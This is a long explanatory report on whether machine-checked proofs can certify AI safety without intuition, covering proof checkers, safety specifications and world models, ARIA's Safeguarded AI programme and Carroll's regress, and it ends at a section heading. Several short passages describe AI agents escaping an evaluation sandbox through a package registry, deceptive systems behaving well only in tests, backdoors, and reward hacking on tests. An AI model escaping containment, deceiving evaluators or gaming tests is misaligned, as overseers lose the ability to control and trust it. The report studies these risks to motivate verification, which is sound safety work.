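# Whether machine-checked proofs can certify AI safety properties without relying on intuition

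## What a machine-checked safety proof is, and what intuition means here

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical derivation that a computer program has checked, step by step, against a fixed list of rules. Mathematicians use such proofs for arguments too long for any referee to check by hand, and engineers routinely use related methods when they design computer chips. Some AI researchers would like developers to deliver AI systems with proofs that they are safe. Anyone could then run the checking program on a proof without having to trust the system, the developer or their own hunches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes one version of this idea and contrasts it with informal safety arguments that rest on "qualitative or pre-theoretic intuitions".

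Whether proofs can remove the need for intuition depends a good deal on what the program checks and which of several things people mean by "intuition".

### What a proof checker compares

A formal proof is written in a formal system, which consists of a formal language, axioms and rules of inference. The language is a set of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas. Axioms are formulas that a proof may use without justification. Each rule of inference allows a proof to add a formula of a certain shape once it contains formulas of certain other shapes. As Trinity College Dublin's *Formal systems* points out, nothing in a formal system gives the symbols an interpretation, which is an assignment of meanings, although people usually care about a system because some useful interpretation exists.

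The most important rule here is modus ponens, which allows us to write B if we have the formulas A and "A → B" (read "if A then B"). LORIA's *Axiomatic system*, notes on propositional logic, defines a rule as a pair made up of a finite list of premises and a conclusion. A formal proof is then a finite sequence of formulas in which every line is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The course notes EECS 70 state the condition for modus ponens in a form that a program could apply directly. Line *i* passes if there are two earlier lines, *j* and *k*, such that line *k* consists of line *j*, an arrow and line *i*.

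A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported formal proof and accepts only if every step follows a fixed rule. Suppose it receives the premises P and P → Q, and a three-line proof of Q:

| Line | Formula | Reason given | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | premise | line 1 with the list of premises |
| 2 | P → Q | premise | line 2 with the list of premises |
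| 3 | Q | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 | the left side of line 2 with line 1, and the right side of line 2 with line 3 |

Each comparison tests whether two expressions have the same symbols in the same order. If line 3 read R, the last comparison would fail. The check would also fail if someone argued backwards, from the premises Q and P → Q to the conclusion P, because the left side of the arrow is P and the other premise is Q. The checker never uses the meaning of P. It would perform the same operations whether P stood for "the valve is shut" or for nothing at all.

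Real checkers do this on a large scale. Metamath, a project whose main library holds over 26,000 proofs built from the axioms of logic and set theory, uses essentially one operation. The checker replaces the variables in an earlier theorem with expressions and confirms that the result matches, symbol for symbol. One step in its proof that 2 + 2 = 4 replaces one variable with "2", another with "(1 + 1)" and a third with a plus sign. Readers who find this last substitution strange are advised to watch the symbols "independent of any meaning". Metamath is also stricter than the table above. In one of its demonstration databases, modus ponens takes four inputs, because the proof must first establish that P and Q are well-formed formulas. This prevents a malformed string such as "t = t)" from being substituted for either.

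### Searching for a proof and checking it

None of this explains where the steps come from. According to the Metamath page, its contributors made intelligent guesses and then verified that they worked. Finding a proof can take years of skilled effort, while checking one only requires following rules.

Proof assistants, which are programs for writing formal proofs, exploit this difference. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Users rarely write out elementary steps. They call tactics, small programs that look for steps by heuristics or brute search, and may now also use a language model. The results then go to the kernel, the small part of the assistant that must check every theorem before it is accepted. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it cannot make a properly working kernel accept an invalid proof. Pollack (1997) concluded in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked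 Proof* that readers can confirm the result without understanding the tactics.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small example of this arrangement, a teaching program for arithmetic with a kernel of 234 lines. Its tactics build a proof as a tree of inert data. The kernel accepts a node labelled "implication" as a proof of A → B only if the rest of the tree proves B with A added to the assumptions. The program also stores the user's original goal separately, so that a faulty tactic cannot swap in an easier one. These precautions follow a 2026 audit of a sibling program, Lambda Lab, which found four defects that together let it announce a finished proof when it had none, because it accepted the tactics' reports of success without checking them.

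Some proof assistants build a tree and check it afterwards. Others use the LCF design, in which a theorem is a special type of data that only a few trusted functions can create, so the assistant checks the proof as it builds it. In both cases, designers try to keep the kernel short. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, few enough for a person to check by hand.

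Proof assistants seldom store the complete formal proof. *What is a formal proof?*, a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, explains that Coq's compiled files contain something closer to instructions, from which the checker reconstructs the derivation as it runs. The full derivation exists only during that run, so in practice a person is left with the checker's result and the ability to run the check again.

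### How a safety claim becomes a theorem

A kernel can check only formulas, so someone has to state a safety claim about a car or a chatbot mathematically. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three components: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The theorem to prove is that S satisfies Φ in E. If the claim is false, a verification tool will typically return a counterexample, a run in which the system breaks Φ. If it is true, some tools also return a certificate, a record that a simpler program can use to confirm the result. Writers on AI safety usually call Φ the specification and E the world model. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit.

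Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. They note that this property is easy to write down without referring to any neural network, even if the car contains several.

A toy version is simple enough to prove in full. A car drives in a straight line towards an object at speed $v$, with a gap $g$ between them. In the world model, the object stands still, the sensors are exact, and the brakes slow the car at a constant rate $b$. The specification is that $g$ never falls below a minimum $m$. The system is a controller that maintains or increases speed only if, at the end of the next time step, the gap will still be at least $m$ plus the stopping distance $v^2/2b$. Otherwise it brakes fully.

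The safety claim covers every starting position and every length of drive. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give the general form. Let $\mathsf{Viol}(S, x, n)$ mean that system S, run on input $x$ for $n$ steps, has broken the specification. Safety is then the statement

$$\forall x\,\forall n\;\neg\mathsf{Viol}(S, x, n),$$

that is, no input and no number of steps ever leads to a violation. Tests cannot establish this unless they cover every case, and in practice they never do. A finite proof can, and Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant: a property that holds at the start, that no step destroys, and that rules out a violation.

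For the car, the invariant is $g \ge m + v^2/2b$. It holds at the start if the car sets off with enough room. When the car maintains or increases its speed, the controller has already checked that the invariant will still hold after the step. When the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. Since a stopping distance is never negative, the invariant guarantees $g \ge m$. Induction on the number of steps extends the result to drives of any length. With patience, a person could write this whole argument in a formal language and have a kernel check it.

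If $b$ is 5 metres per second squared, $m$ is 2 metres and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 40 metres, so the controller keeps a gap of at least 42 metres. On a wet road, the brakes might provide only half that deceleration. The car would then need 80 metres to stop, and would hit the object if it started braking 42 metres away. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes the brakes provide the full deceleration.

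### Three things called intuition

Pollack starts from the position that nobody comes to believe a theorem without some personal experience of understanding, and that this experience draws on intuition. That may be right, but "intuition" covers at least three abilities, and an argument about one often does not apply to the others.

Philosophers often use "intuition" to mean rational insight, which is seeing without further argument that a statement is true or that a step follows. For example, someone who considers "P" and "if P then Q" may simply see that Q must hold. Philosophers dispute whether everyone who accepts a proof needs this insight, partly because justifying a rule by citing another rule threatens a regress, since the second rule would need justification too.

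A much more basic ability is recognizing symbols and finite patterns, such as seeing that the letter at the end of line 2 is the same as the one on line 3. The mathematician David Hilbert regarded this as a distinct and important kind of intuition. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he held that the secure core of mathematics concerns the shapes of concrete signs, which people grasp in "immediate experience prior to all thought".

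Confirming that a step matches a rule is different from recognizing that the rule preserves truth, though the two are easy to confuse because they happen together in the three-line proof. If a checker had a rule that allowed the backwards argument, from Q and P → Q to P, a careful person could still confirm every match without error. Yet the rule can lead from truths to a falsehood. It may be true that the street gets wet when it rains, and that the street is wet now, but false that it rained, because the water came from a burst pipe. Comparing shapes will not reveal this flaw in the rule. Much of the disagreement is about whether revealing it requires insight, or whether a further proof or a record of experience with the rule could be enough.

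The remaining ability is expert judgement that a formal statement captures what people mean by "safe". A traffic engineer who reads $g \ge m$ has to decide whether that is what everyone wanted. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway keeps its distance from the object ahead but may well be hit from behind. Such judgement can be slow, well argued and backed by accident statistics, so "intuition" is a slightly unfair name for it. The name persists because no formal rule settles the matter. According to Pollack, a machine cannot answer the question because one side of the comparison, what people had in mind, is informal. He did allow that in mathematics the gap might close one day, once the basic notions have accepted formal definitions and mathematicians state new conjectures in those terms from the outset.

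### Four questions about any certificate

When someone presents a certificate and says that it shows an AI system to be safe, there are four things to ask:

1. Is the proof valid, in that every step follows by the rules?
2. Is the checker correct?
3. Does the proved statement say what people meant?
4. Does the world model fit the world?

The four questions need not have the same answer about intuition. One could consistently hold that recognising symbols is enough for the first question while the third requires expert judgement. One could also consistently hold that line 3 of the three-line proof already relies on rational insight.

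Other writers divide the problem differently. Pollack asks two questions, whether the files contain a real derivation and what theorem it proves, and Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes much the same distinction. Kang and Kim have four conditions, but they count the consistency of the axioms separately from the soundness of the checking program. This report puts both under its second question, because a failure of either could let a false statement through.

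A machine can answer only the first question, by running the checker. But according to the Trinity College Dublin notes, mechanical checking helps only if the checking algorithm is correct, and people usually rely on an informal proof for that. The check also depends on a compiler and a physical computer, and the proof depends on its axioms. Kang and Kim show that, for safety theorems of the form above, the axioms need only not contradict one another. If a theory proved an unsafe system safe, some run of the system would break the specification. Confirming this is a finite computation, and any theory with basic arithmetic can prove the outcome of a finite computation. The theory would therefore also prove the system unsafe, and so contradict itself.

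To answer the third question, Pollack argues, a person needs to read only the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions it depends on, and can skip the lemmas once the checker has accepted the proof. The person must still trust some software, because they read text on a screen while the kernel works on an internal representation of it. A clear theorem may also leave out a property that the system needs. According to *Sciduction* (2012), engineers who ask when they have finished verifying a design often mean "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?"

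As for the world model, Kang and Kim give a case from July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. They got out through the package registry, a server that supplies software components. The people who validated the sandbox had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents discovered they could also make it send requests of its own. Nobody had proved the sandbox safe, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof that treated the registry the same way would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

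## The view that trust can stop at a small proof checker

The most hopeful answer to the four questions relies almost entirely on one short program. People who hold this view will let any system, even one that nobody understands, search for a proof, because they will then check the result with a program short enough for a person to read. They have to trust only what engineers call the trusted base: the kernel (the core of the checker), the compiler and hardware used to run it, the axioms, and the statement that the proof establishes. They don't have to trust the developer or the AI system that wrote the proof.

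The view rests on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare these to finding a needle in a haystack and recognising it as a needle. They conclude that "humans need not understand the system or proof", only the few hundred lines of code that do the checking.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, estimate roughly how much harder it is to find a proof than to check one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about $10^{30}$ strings of length 100. A blind search might have to go through most of them, while a checker reads one string once. Metamath's checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Guessing an intermediate result that splits the proof into two halves of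 50 symbols reduces the number of candidates from $2^{100}$ to $2^{50} + 2^{50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at such guesses.

### Two designs that keep the kernel small

Both of the main designs are much older than modern AI. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started the Automath project in the late 1960s to write mathematics in a language that a computer could check. A proof assistant meets what researchers later called de Bruijn's criterion if, for every theorem, it produces a complete proof object that a separate, simple program can check. Because the proof object is just data, a sceptic can ignore the assistant, however large and buggy it has become, write a new checker from the published rules and run it on the file. If several people do this independently, a bad proof gets through only if every checker wrongly accepts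 it or the rules themselves are flawed.

Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, came to the other design partly because of limited computer memory. In the early 1970s he built his first proof assistant at Stanford, named LCF after its logic, the Logic for Computable Functions. It stored every proof step, and long proofs filled the machine's memory. At Edinburgh he decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps. This is safe only if programs cannot create a theorem without proving it, so he and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, that could enforce this restriction. ML allows only the kernel's functions, one for each axiom and rule, to produce a value of type "theorem". The function for modus ponens takes a theorem A → B and a theorem A and returns the theorem B. If the inputs do not match, it returns an error.

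The two designs differ in what an outsider must do to check a proof. With an LCF-style system that keeps no record, the outsider must rerun the whole construction and trust the programming language to protect the theorem type. The proof script is a program, and a regulator might hesitate to run one from a suspect AI system. A proof object avoids this problem because the regulator's checker only reads it. De Bruijn's design is therefore better for certificates that pass between parties who distrust each other, although many modern proof assistants combine the two designs.

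### Proofs from an untrusted author

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, apply all this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Their premise is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, and people can check its proofs on cheap, reliable hardware. People can therefore demand a safety proof from a system without first settling whether its goals match theirs. In Tegmark and Omohundro's words, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They also want people to control the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

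Evidence from tests, by contrast, depends on what the tested system is like. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a deceptive system could recognise a test environment and behave well only there. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Tests can miss problems even without malice. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A proof about all inputs covers those that no tester thought of. Dalrymple makes a related point about training in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, the British research agency that funds his work. An AI system rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem. That is much harder when the reward comes from a trusted kernel, because the system must prove its code correct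 in every case.

It is safe to ignore who wrote a proof only if the checker withstands hostile input, which is a stronger requirement than coping with honest mistakes. A clever system cannot prove a falsehood from sound rules, but it might get a faulty checker to accept a bad proof, and an adversary would look for such soundness bugs. On the hardware side, Tegmark and Omohundro write that the security of their scheme rests on the devices that check proofs, and they ask for proofs that those devices will detect every physically possible form of tampering.

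They also make the much stronger claim that provable safety is the *only* path to controllable AGI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in all models (all interpretations that satisfy the axioms). Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

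This argument depends mostly on the machine and its environment being finite. If the environment is also fully described, someone could in principle list every state that the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or amount to a proof of safety. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. A proof can exist and still be far too long to write down, so a system may be safe even though nobody will ever prove it. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, without a proof, people facing an adversary more capable than their testers have little basis for confidence.

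Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, but they do not expect the deployed systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. AI would instead turn the discoveries into conventional code with a proof attached, and chips would be built to run only such code. A DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. They worry that a black-box system may already need to be an AGI to express everything it knows as code, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI extract the algorithms from the first one's network.

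### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined Dalrymple and colleagues in a less absolute proposal. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as the verifier gets more computing time. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where it simplifies.

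The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the training data contain the assumptions implicitly | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
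| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that keeps adjusting its test inputs to provoke failures | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof concise enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count a verifier as strong only at level 8 or above. At level 8, finite testing comes with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities remains uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that this probability is zero is a special case. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof. For formal proofs, however, the proposal treats level 9 as enough, because people can read the checker instead. This is the purest form of the view that trust can stop at a small checker, and it allows the scheme to use proofs that are millions of steps long.

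Within one system, engineers might model a robot's sensors very rigorously and the people around it much more loosely. For example, they could specify a set of actions those people might take, without assigning probabilities, and require the proof to hold for every action.

The scheme also does not require a perfect world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for $n$ steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues then calculate that the system is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, this bound is about 90% for 100,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps, even if the proof is flawless. A proof checker cannot supply $\epsilon$, and critics of the approach concentrate on this. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies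 on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Rice's theorem and the reply to it

A result in the theory of computation seems to rule the project out, because it implies that no program can always determine correctly whether any given program will ever open a certain valve. Suppose a program D could do this. For any program P that has no access to the valve, we can write a program Q that runs P and then opens the valve if P finishes. Q opens the valve if and only if P finishes. We could therefore use D to determine, for every P, whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every such property that some programs have and others lack.

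Several authors have applied this argument to AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, assume that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal computer can run, and infer that strict containment would require an infeasible simulation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem directly. Safety concerns what a system does, so no procedure can decide it for all systems over an unlimited range of inputs, although structural facts about a program, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, are decidable. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that a consistent formal framework will leave some safe systems without a proof of safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit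 in its title, for gatekeepers that control AI agents.

These theorems concern a procedure that must give the right answer for every program. A developer who wants a certificate has the much easier task of supplying a proof for one program, and may design that program so that a proof exists. In the valve example, the developer can put a guard around Q that intercepts each command and discards any that would open the valve. The guarded program never opens the valve, and the proof is short because it only has to cover the guard and doesn't depend on whether P finishes.

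A gatekeeper that runs only programs with a safety proof has to check whether a given file is a valid proof, which is a finite task, rather than decide whether the program itself is safe. In exchange for this reliability, it rejects some safe programs that lack a proof, and incompleteness guarantees that there will always be some. Engineers already accept this tradeoff in other fields. An aviation authority, for example, can refuse to certify an aircraft without showing that it would crash.

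Rice's theorem therefore does not defeat this view in principle. It still applies to someone who receives a finished, opaque system and wants a method that will always determine whether it is safe. It also limits what a system may do after its proof passes the check, because a program that rewrites itself or runs untrusted code needs either a fresh proof each time or a guard that enforces the property whatever the new code does. Guards suit properties that a simple program can test one action at a time, such as whether the system opens a valve. No one has yet written such a test for whether it gives harmful advice.

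### Proof-carrying code

The model for this arrangement dates from the 1990s, when the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code. He was concerned with programs that arrive from strangers, such as extensions to an operating system. The exchange works like this:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the data packet it receives and no other memory.
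2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host scans the program and computes a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that every instruction obeys the policy.
4. The host's checker tests whether the supplied proof proves that formula. If it does, the program runs.

Suppose the program reads byte number $i$ of an $n$-byte packet, counting from zero. The verification condition includes the requirement that $i < n$ whenever the program reaches the read instruction. If the program first compares $i$ with $n$ and skips the read when $i$ is too large, the proof of this part takes one line. If an attacker deletes the comparison but leaves the old proof attached, the host computes a new formula from the altered program. Nothing in that formula implies that $i < n$, so the old proof fails the check. The host can detect this without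 a signature from the supplier or a judgment about the supplier's honesty.

The third step matters a great deal for AI. Because the host derives the formula from the program it is about to run, the supplier cannot submit a valid proof about some other, safer program. The trusted base therefore includes the tool that derives the formula as well as the checker.

Early applications covered narrow properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as if it were another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to any property people can specify. They argue that this is now feasible because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to find. They would also divide large programs into packages and subroutines, each with its own proof, so that nobody has to verify the whole program at once.

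### How well AI systems write proofs

The labour required has always been the main practical argument against this programme. Nora Ammann, who has directed ARIA's work in this area, gives the standard example in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Expert attackers did fail to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, in a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. But at seL4's rate, a million lines of code would take nearly 3,000 person-years.

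AI has quickly changed the search for proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and that a system from Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. People had already proved these theorems, so the systems were rediscovering known results. According to Ammann's letter, DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs in 2024 that reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

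By 2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had not proved. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". On 1 August, the company announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten more problems, each open for at least ten years, and this time it included Lean versions of the proofs. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and Lean files with no instances of "sorry", the word that Lean users write in place of a missing step.

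The August release is an almost pure example of what this view recommends. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Someone who knows nothing about how Astra works can rerun the Lean files, but they still have to confirm that the ten formal statements match the ten problems.

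The cost of finding the solutions is less certain than the headlines suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which puts the computation at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read this figure as the limit for each problem and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. As quoted, the figure covers finding the arguments but not writing them in Lean. Even a cost a hundred times higher would be small compared with the cost of a career spent on one of these problems. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI credited the newly released Astra with results on decades-old problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography, and that Anthropic and Google had also announced advances.

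Safety certificates need proofs about programs, though, and the published success rates for those are lower and older. Ammann's letter cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Given only the specification, off-the-shelf models produced code with an accepted proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a second language and 27% in Lean. This order is awkward for anyone who wants to trust only a small kernel, because Dafny passes most of the proof work to a large automatic solver that users must then trust, whereas Lean's small kernel must accept every step. The tasks differed between languages, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, and models have improved a good deal since.

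A result from early 2026 supports the same conclusion as the mathematics. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI without special training in theorem proving to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer. The new version includes a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. zlib is real software, but its specification is unusually precise, so this success provides little evidence of how often AI could prove the properties that people want from an AI agent.

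### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The largest attempt described here to put the view into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann recalls that the original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify it.

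ARIA has since given up much of that plan. It had been about to award £18 million to a team that would develop machine-learning capabilities for the gatekeeper workflow. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explains that frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and he now expected many of those capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him. He thought ARIA would probably select nobody, and the agency cancelled the award. Ammann's thesis redirects the money to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. It also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

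By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new projects sharing £22 million. They test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, with targets ranging from AI agent containment to code on millions of Android devices. A further call opened on ARIA's funding page on 4 September. It invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the awards as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

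This is a narrower experiment than the original one. Most of these projects will show how cheaply AI can prove things about conventional software. Few bear directly on whether a checker can make a powerful AI system safe to deploy, although the work on containing agents comes close. An operating system with fewer vulnerabilities would help confine an untrusted AI, but success in verifying conventional software would leave the question of safe deployment largely open.

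The thesis keeps the view's central idea, that AI does the hard work of searching for proofs "while the checker stays small and trusted". Ammann adds that as proofs become easier to produce, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, and must audit them more carefully. In her letter to prospective applicants, she suggests verifying the proof checkers themselves, because their soundness matters more once AI systems produce proofs at scale.

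## The view that accepting any proof requires insight into its rules

Suppose a regulator takes the advice of Dalrymple and colleagues and reads the checker instead of the proof. She can confirm that one function in its few hundred lines applies modus ponens correctly, but the code contains no reason to think that B is true whenever A and A → B are true. Rationalists, who hold that reason alone can justify some beliefs about the world, conclude that she has to see this for herself. In their view, a short checker can greatly reduce how much a person has to see in this way, but cannot eliminate it.

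### Carroll's regress

Discussions of this view usually start from a three-page comic dialogue, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him to write down a small piece of Euclid in his notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
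- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that a reader might not accept Z for either of two reasons. He might grant that Z follows from A and B but doubt A or B. Or he might accept A and B but not the hypothetical statement "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat him as the second kind of reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

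The attempt goes as follows:

1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical. The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes it in the notebook, where it becomes C.
2. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise observes that this is another hypothetical, and that a person who failed to see its truth could accept A, B and C but still not Z. He will grant it once Achilles has written it down as D.
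3. Achilles announces that they have finished. The Tortoise accepts A, B, C and D, and asks what would happen if he still refused Z. Achilles replies that Logic would take him "by the throat" and force him. The Tortoise considers anything that Logic has to tell him worth writing down, so Achilles enters it as E.
4. The narrator leaves and comes back some months later. Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

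The Tortoise grants every statement that Achilles puts to him. The first addition, C, arguably fills a gap, because a reader might not have noticed how A and B bear on Z. Once C is in the notebook, Z follows by modus ponens. D, E and all the later entries are true whatever A, B and Z mean, but they get Achilles no closer to Z, because the Tortoise believes these truths about modus ponens without ever applying it.

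Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, although serious logicians had responded to his barbershop paradox the year before. Philosophers now consider the dialogue a classic, and most take it to show that rules of inference differ in kind from premises. Pavese draws the related lesson that nobody can reason without presuppositions, because we can't turn them all into premises.

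Carroll's argument leaves open which rules we need. As Weatherson (2009) points out in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, it is consistent with our needing only one, modus ponens. Some textbook systems for propositional logic have modus ponens as their only rule and use axioms in place of the others, but a system with no rules could prove only its axioms.

### Quine's version

In *Truth by Convention* (1936), W. V. Quine examined the idea that nobody has to see that modus ponens is valid, because the rule is part of what people decided "if" means. He argued that this leads to the regress in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, since applying a general convention to a particular inference already requires logic.

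There are infinitely many logical truths, so people cannot adopt them one at a time. They need general conventions. Quine's convention for "if" amounts to this: whenever a statement x is true, and the statement "if x then y" is true, y is to be true. Suppose someone wants to apply it to "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the street is wet", both of which are true. She reasons like this:

1. By the convention, if those two statements are true, then "The street is wet" is to be true.
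2. Those two statements are true.
3. So "The street is wet" is to be true.

The step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 itself uses modus ponens. If the convention is what makes modus ponens valid, she has to apply the convention again to lines 1 and 2, and that application will end with another modus ponens step. In Quine's words, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". Line 1 has a similar problem, because getting from "whenever" to this particular case also takes an inference. Quine adds that nobody could announce the conventions to people who did not already understand "if", "not" and "every".

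Quine considers a way out, which is that people might adopt a convention through their behaviour and put it into words later, just as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. He concedes that this fits what we do. But when people agree that "Cambridge" will mean the one in England, we can say what the agreement was and when they made it. He finds it hard to say what adopting a convention consisted in if nobody could state it until after everyone had adopted it. Calling logic conventional in this sense may add nothing to the observation that people firmly accept it.

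### Rules in a notebook and rules in code

A computer program is a much clearer case of a rule that exists in behaviour. A very simple checker might keep a list of accepted formulas and accept a new line only if it already appears on the list. If the list contains only P and P → Q, the checker rejects Q because it finds no match. Storing the rule as one more formula on the list, (P ∧ (P → Q)) → Q, where ∧ means "and", does not change the result, and neither does adding more formulas of this kind.

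If a programmer instead adds a few lines of code that search the list for any pair A and A → B and then add B, the checker accepts Q immediately. The regress never starts because the processor runs the new code without needing a formula that permits it. *Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) describes the Tortoise's trick in similar terms. The Tortoise takes a rule of the metalanguage, the language in which people talk about formulas, and rewrites it as a sentence of the object language, the language of the formulas themselves. Once rewritten as a sentence, the rule no longer allows anyone to infer the conclusion.

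This solves a real problem by explaining how a machine, or presumably a brain, can make an inference without first making an endless series of others, so the Tortoise's regress does not prevent a proof checker from halting.

It does not explain why anyone should believe the checker's verdict. Suppose another programmer writes code that searches for B and A → B and then adds A. This is the backwards argument that leads from a wet street to rain even when a burst pipe is to blame. The code needs no extra premises either, and it runs just as fast and halts just as reliably. Both machines execute their rules perfectly, so perfect execution can't be what makes one of the verdicts worth believing. (Saul Kripke, reading Wittgenstein, doubted that a machine's behaviour even settles which rule it is following.)

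### Descartes and BonJour on seeing that a step follows

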